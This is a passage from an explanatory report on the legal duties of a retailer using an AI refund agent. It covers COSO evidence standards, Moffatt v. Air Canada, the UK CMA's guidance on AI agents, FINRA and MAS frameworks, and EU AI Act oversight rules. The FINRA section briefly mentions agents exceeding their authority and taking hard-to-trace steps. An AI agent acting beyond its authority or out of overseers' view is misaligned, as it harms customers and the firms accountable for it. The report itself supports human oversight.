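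COSO's guidance isn't law, but it gives a practical test for how much evidence a company needs. A company relies on AI when it uses the AI's output as evidence that a financial control works. If the retailer cites the model checker's approvals as proof that its refunds are valid, COSO would expect it to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, show how it resolved exceptions, and keep the evidence. If employees recheck a sample themselves and record the results, COSO accepts lighter documentation of the AI. The retailer's daily sample is therefore also useful to its auditors.

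### What the retailer owes its customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about bereavement fares, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt C$812.02, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

PYMNTS concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model tells customers. The Air Canada ruling is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because it came from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. But a retailer would be unwise to rely on the argument that failed for Air Canada. If its agent tells a customer that she qualifies for $60, the retailer may have to pay, whatever its policy says.

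The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, uses refunds as one of the examples in its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Under the guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. The CMA expects the business to train the agent on customers' legal rights and the business's returns terms, have someone with suitable experience review the agent's conversations regularly, and fix problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and have to compensate customers.

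The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is. The CMA also asks for a "human in the loop" who checks that the agent is deciding correctly. In its refund example, it calls for regular reviews but doesn't mention approval before each payment, so the retailer's random samples seem to fit the guidance. The sample of refusals matters most, because in those cases the retailer may have denied someone a legal right.

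### Rules for financial firms

FINRA's report covers brokerage firms, not shops. FINRA's existing rules, including a firm's duty to supervise its business, apply whatever technology the firm uses. The report warns that agents may exceed their authority and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where people should oversee agents and how to track and restrict what agents do, but it creates no new duty to approve each action.

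US banks have less guidance. Hsu and colleagues note that federal regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has published a more specific framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for financial firms whose agents act on their own, for example by initiating payments or approving credit. It covers what an agent may do, how the firm checks an action before it takes effect, and what records the firm keeps. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that the framework is a proposal and doesn't set out what MAS expects of firms. A retailer outside finance has no duty to follow it, but the refund service already does much of what it describes.

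### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

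An ordinary refund agent doesn't appear to fall under Article 14. Annex III covers areas such as education, employment, credit scoring and public benefits, but not shop refunds. Article 50 does apply to ordinary chatbots, which must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious.

A European version of Robodebt, by contrast, would fall under Article 14, because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The retailer could also fall under Article 14 if it used an AI model to judge its refund reviewers, because Annex III includes AI that evaluates employees' performance. It should take legal advice before doing so.
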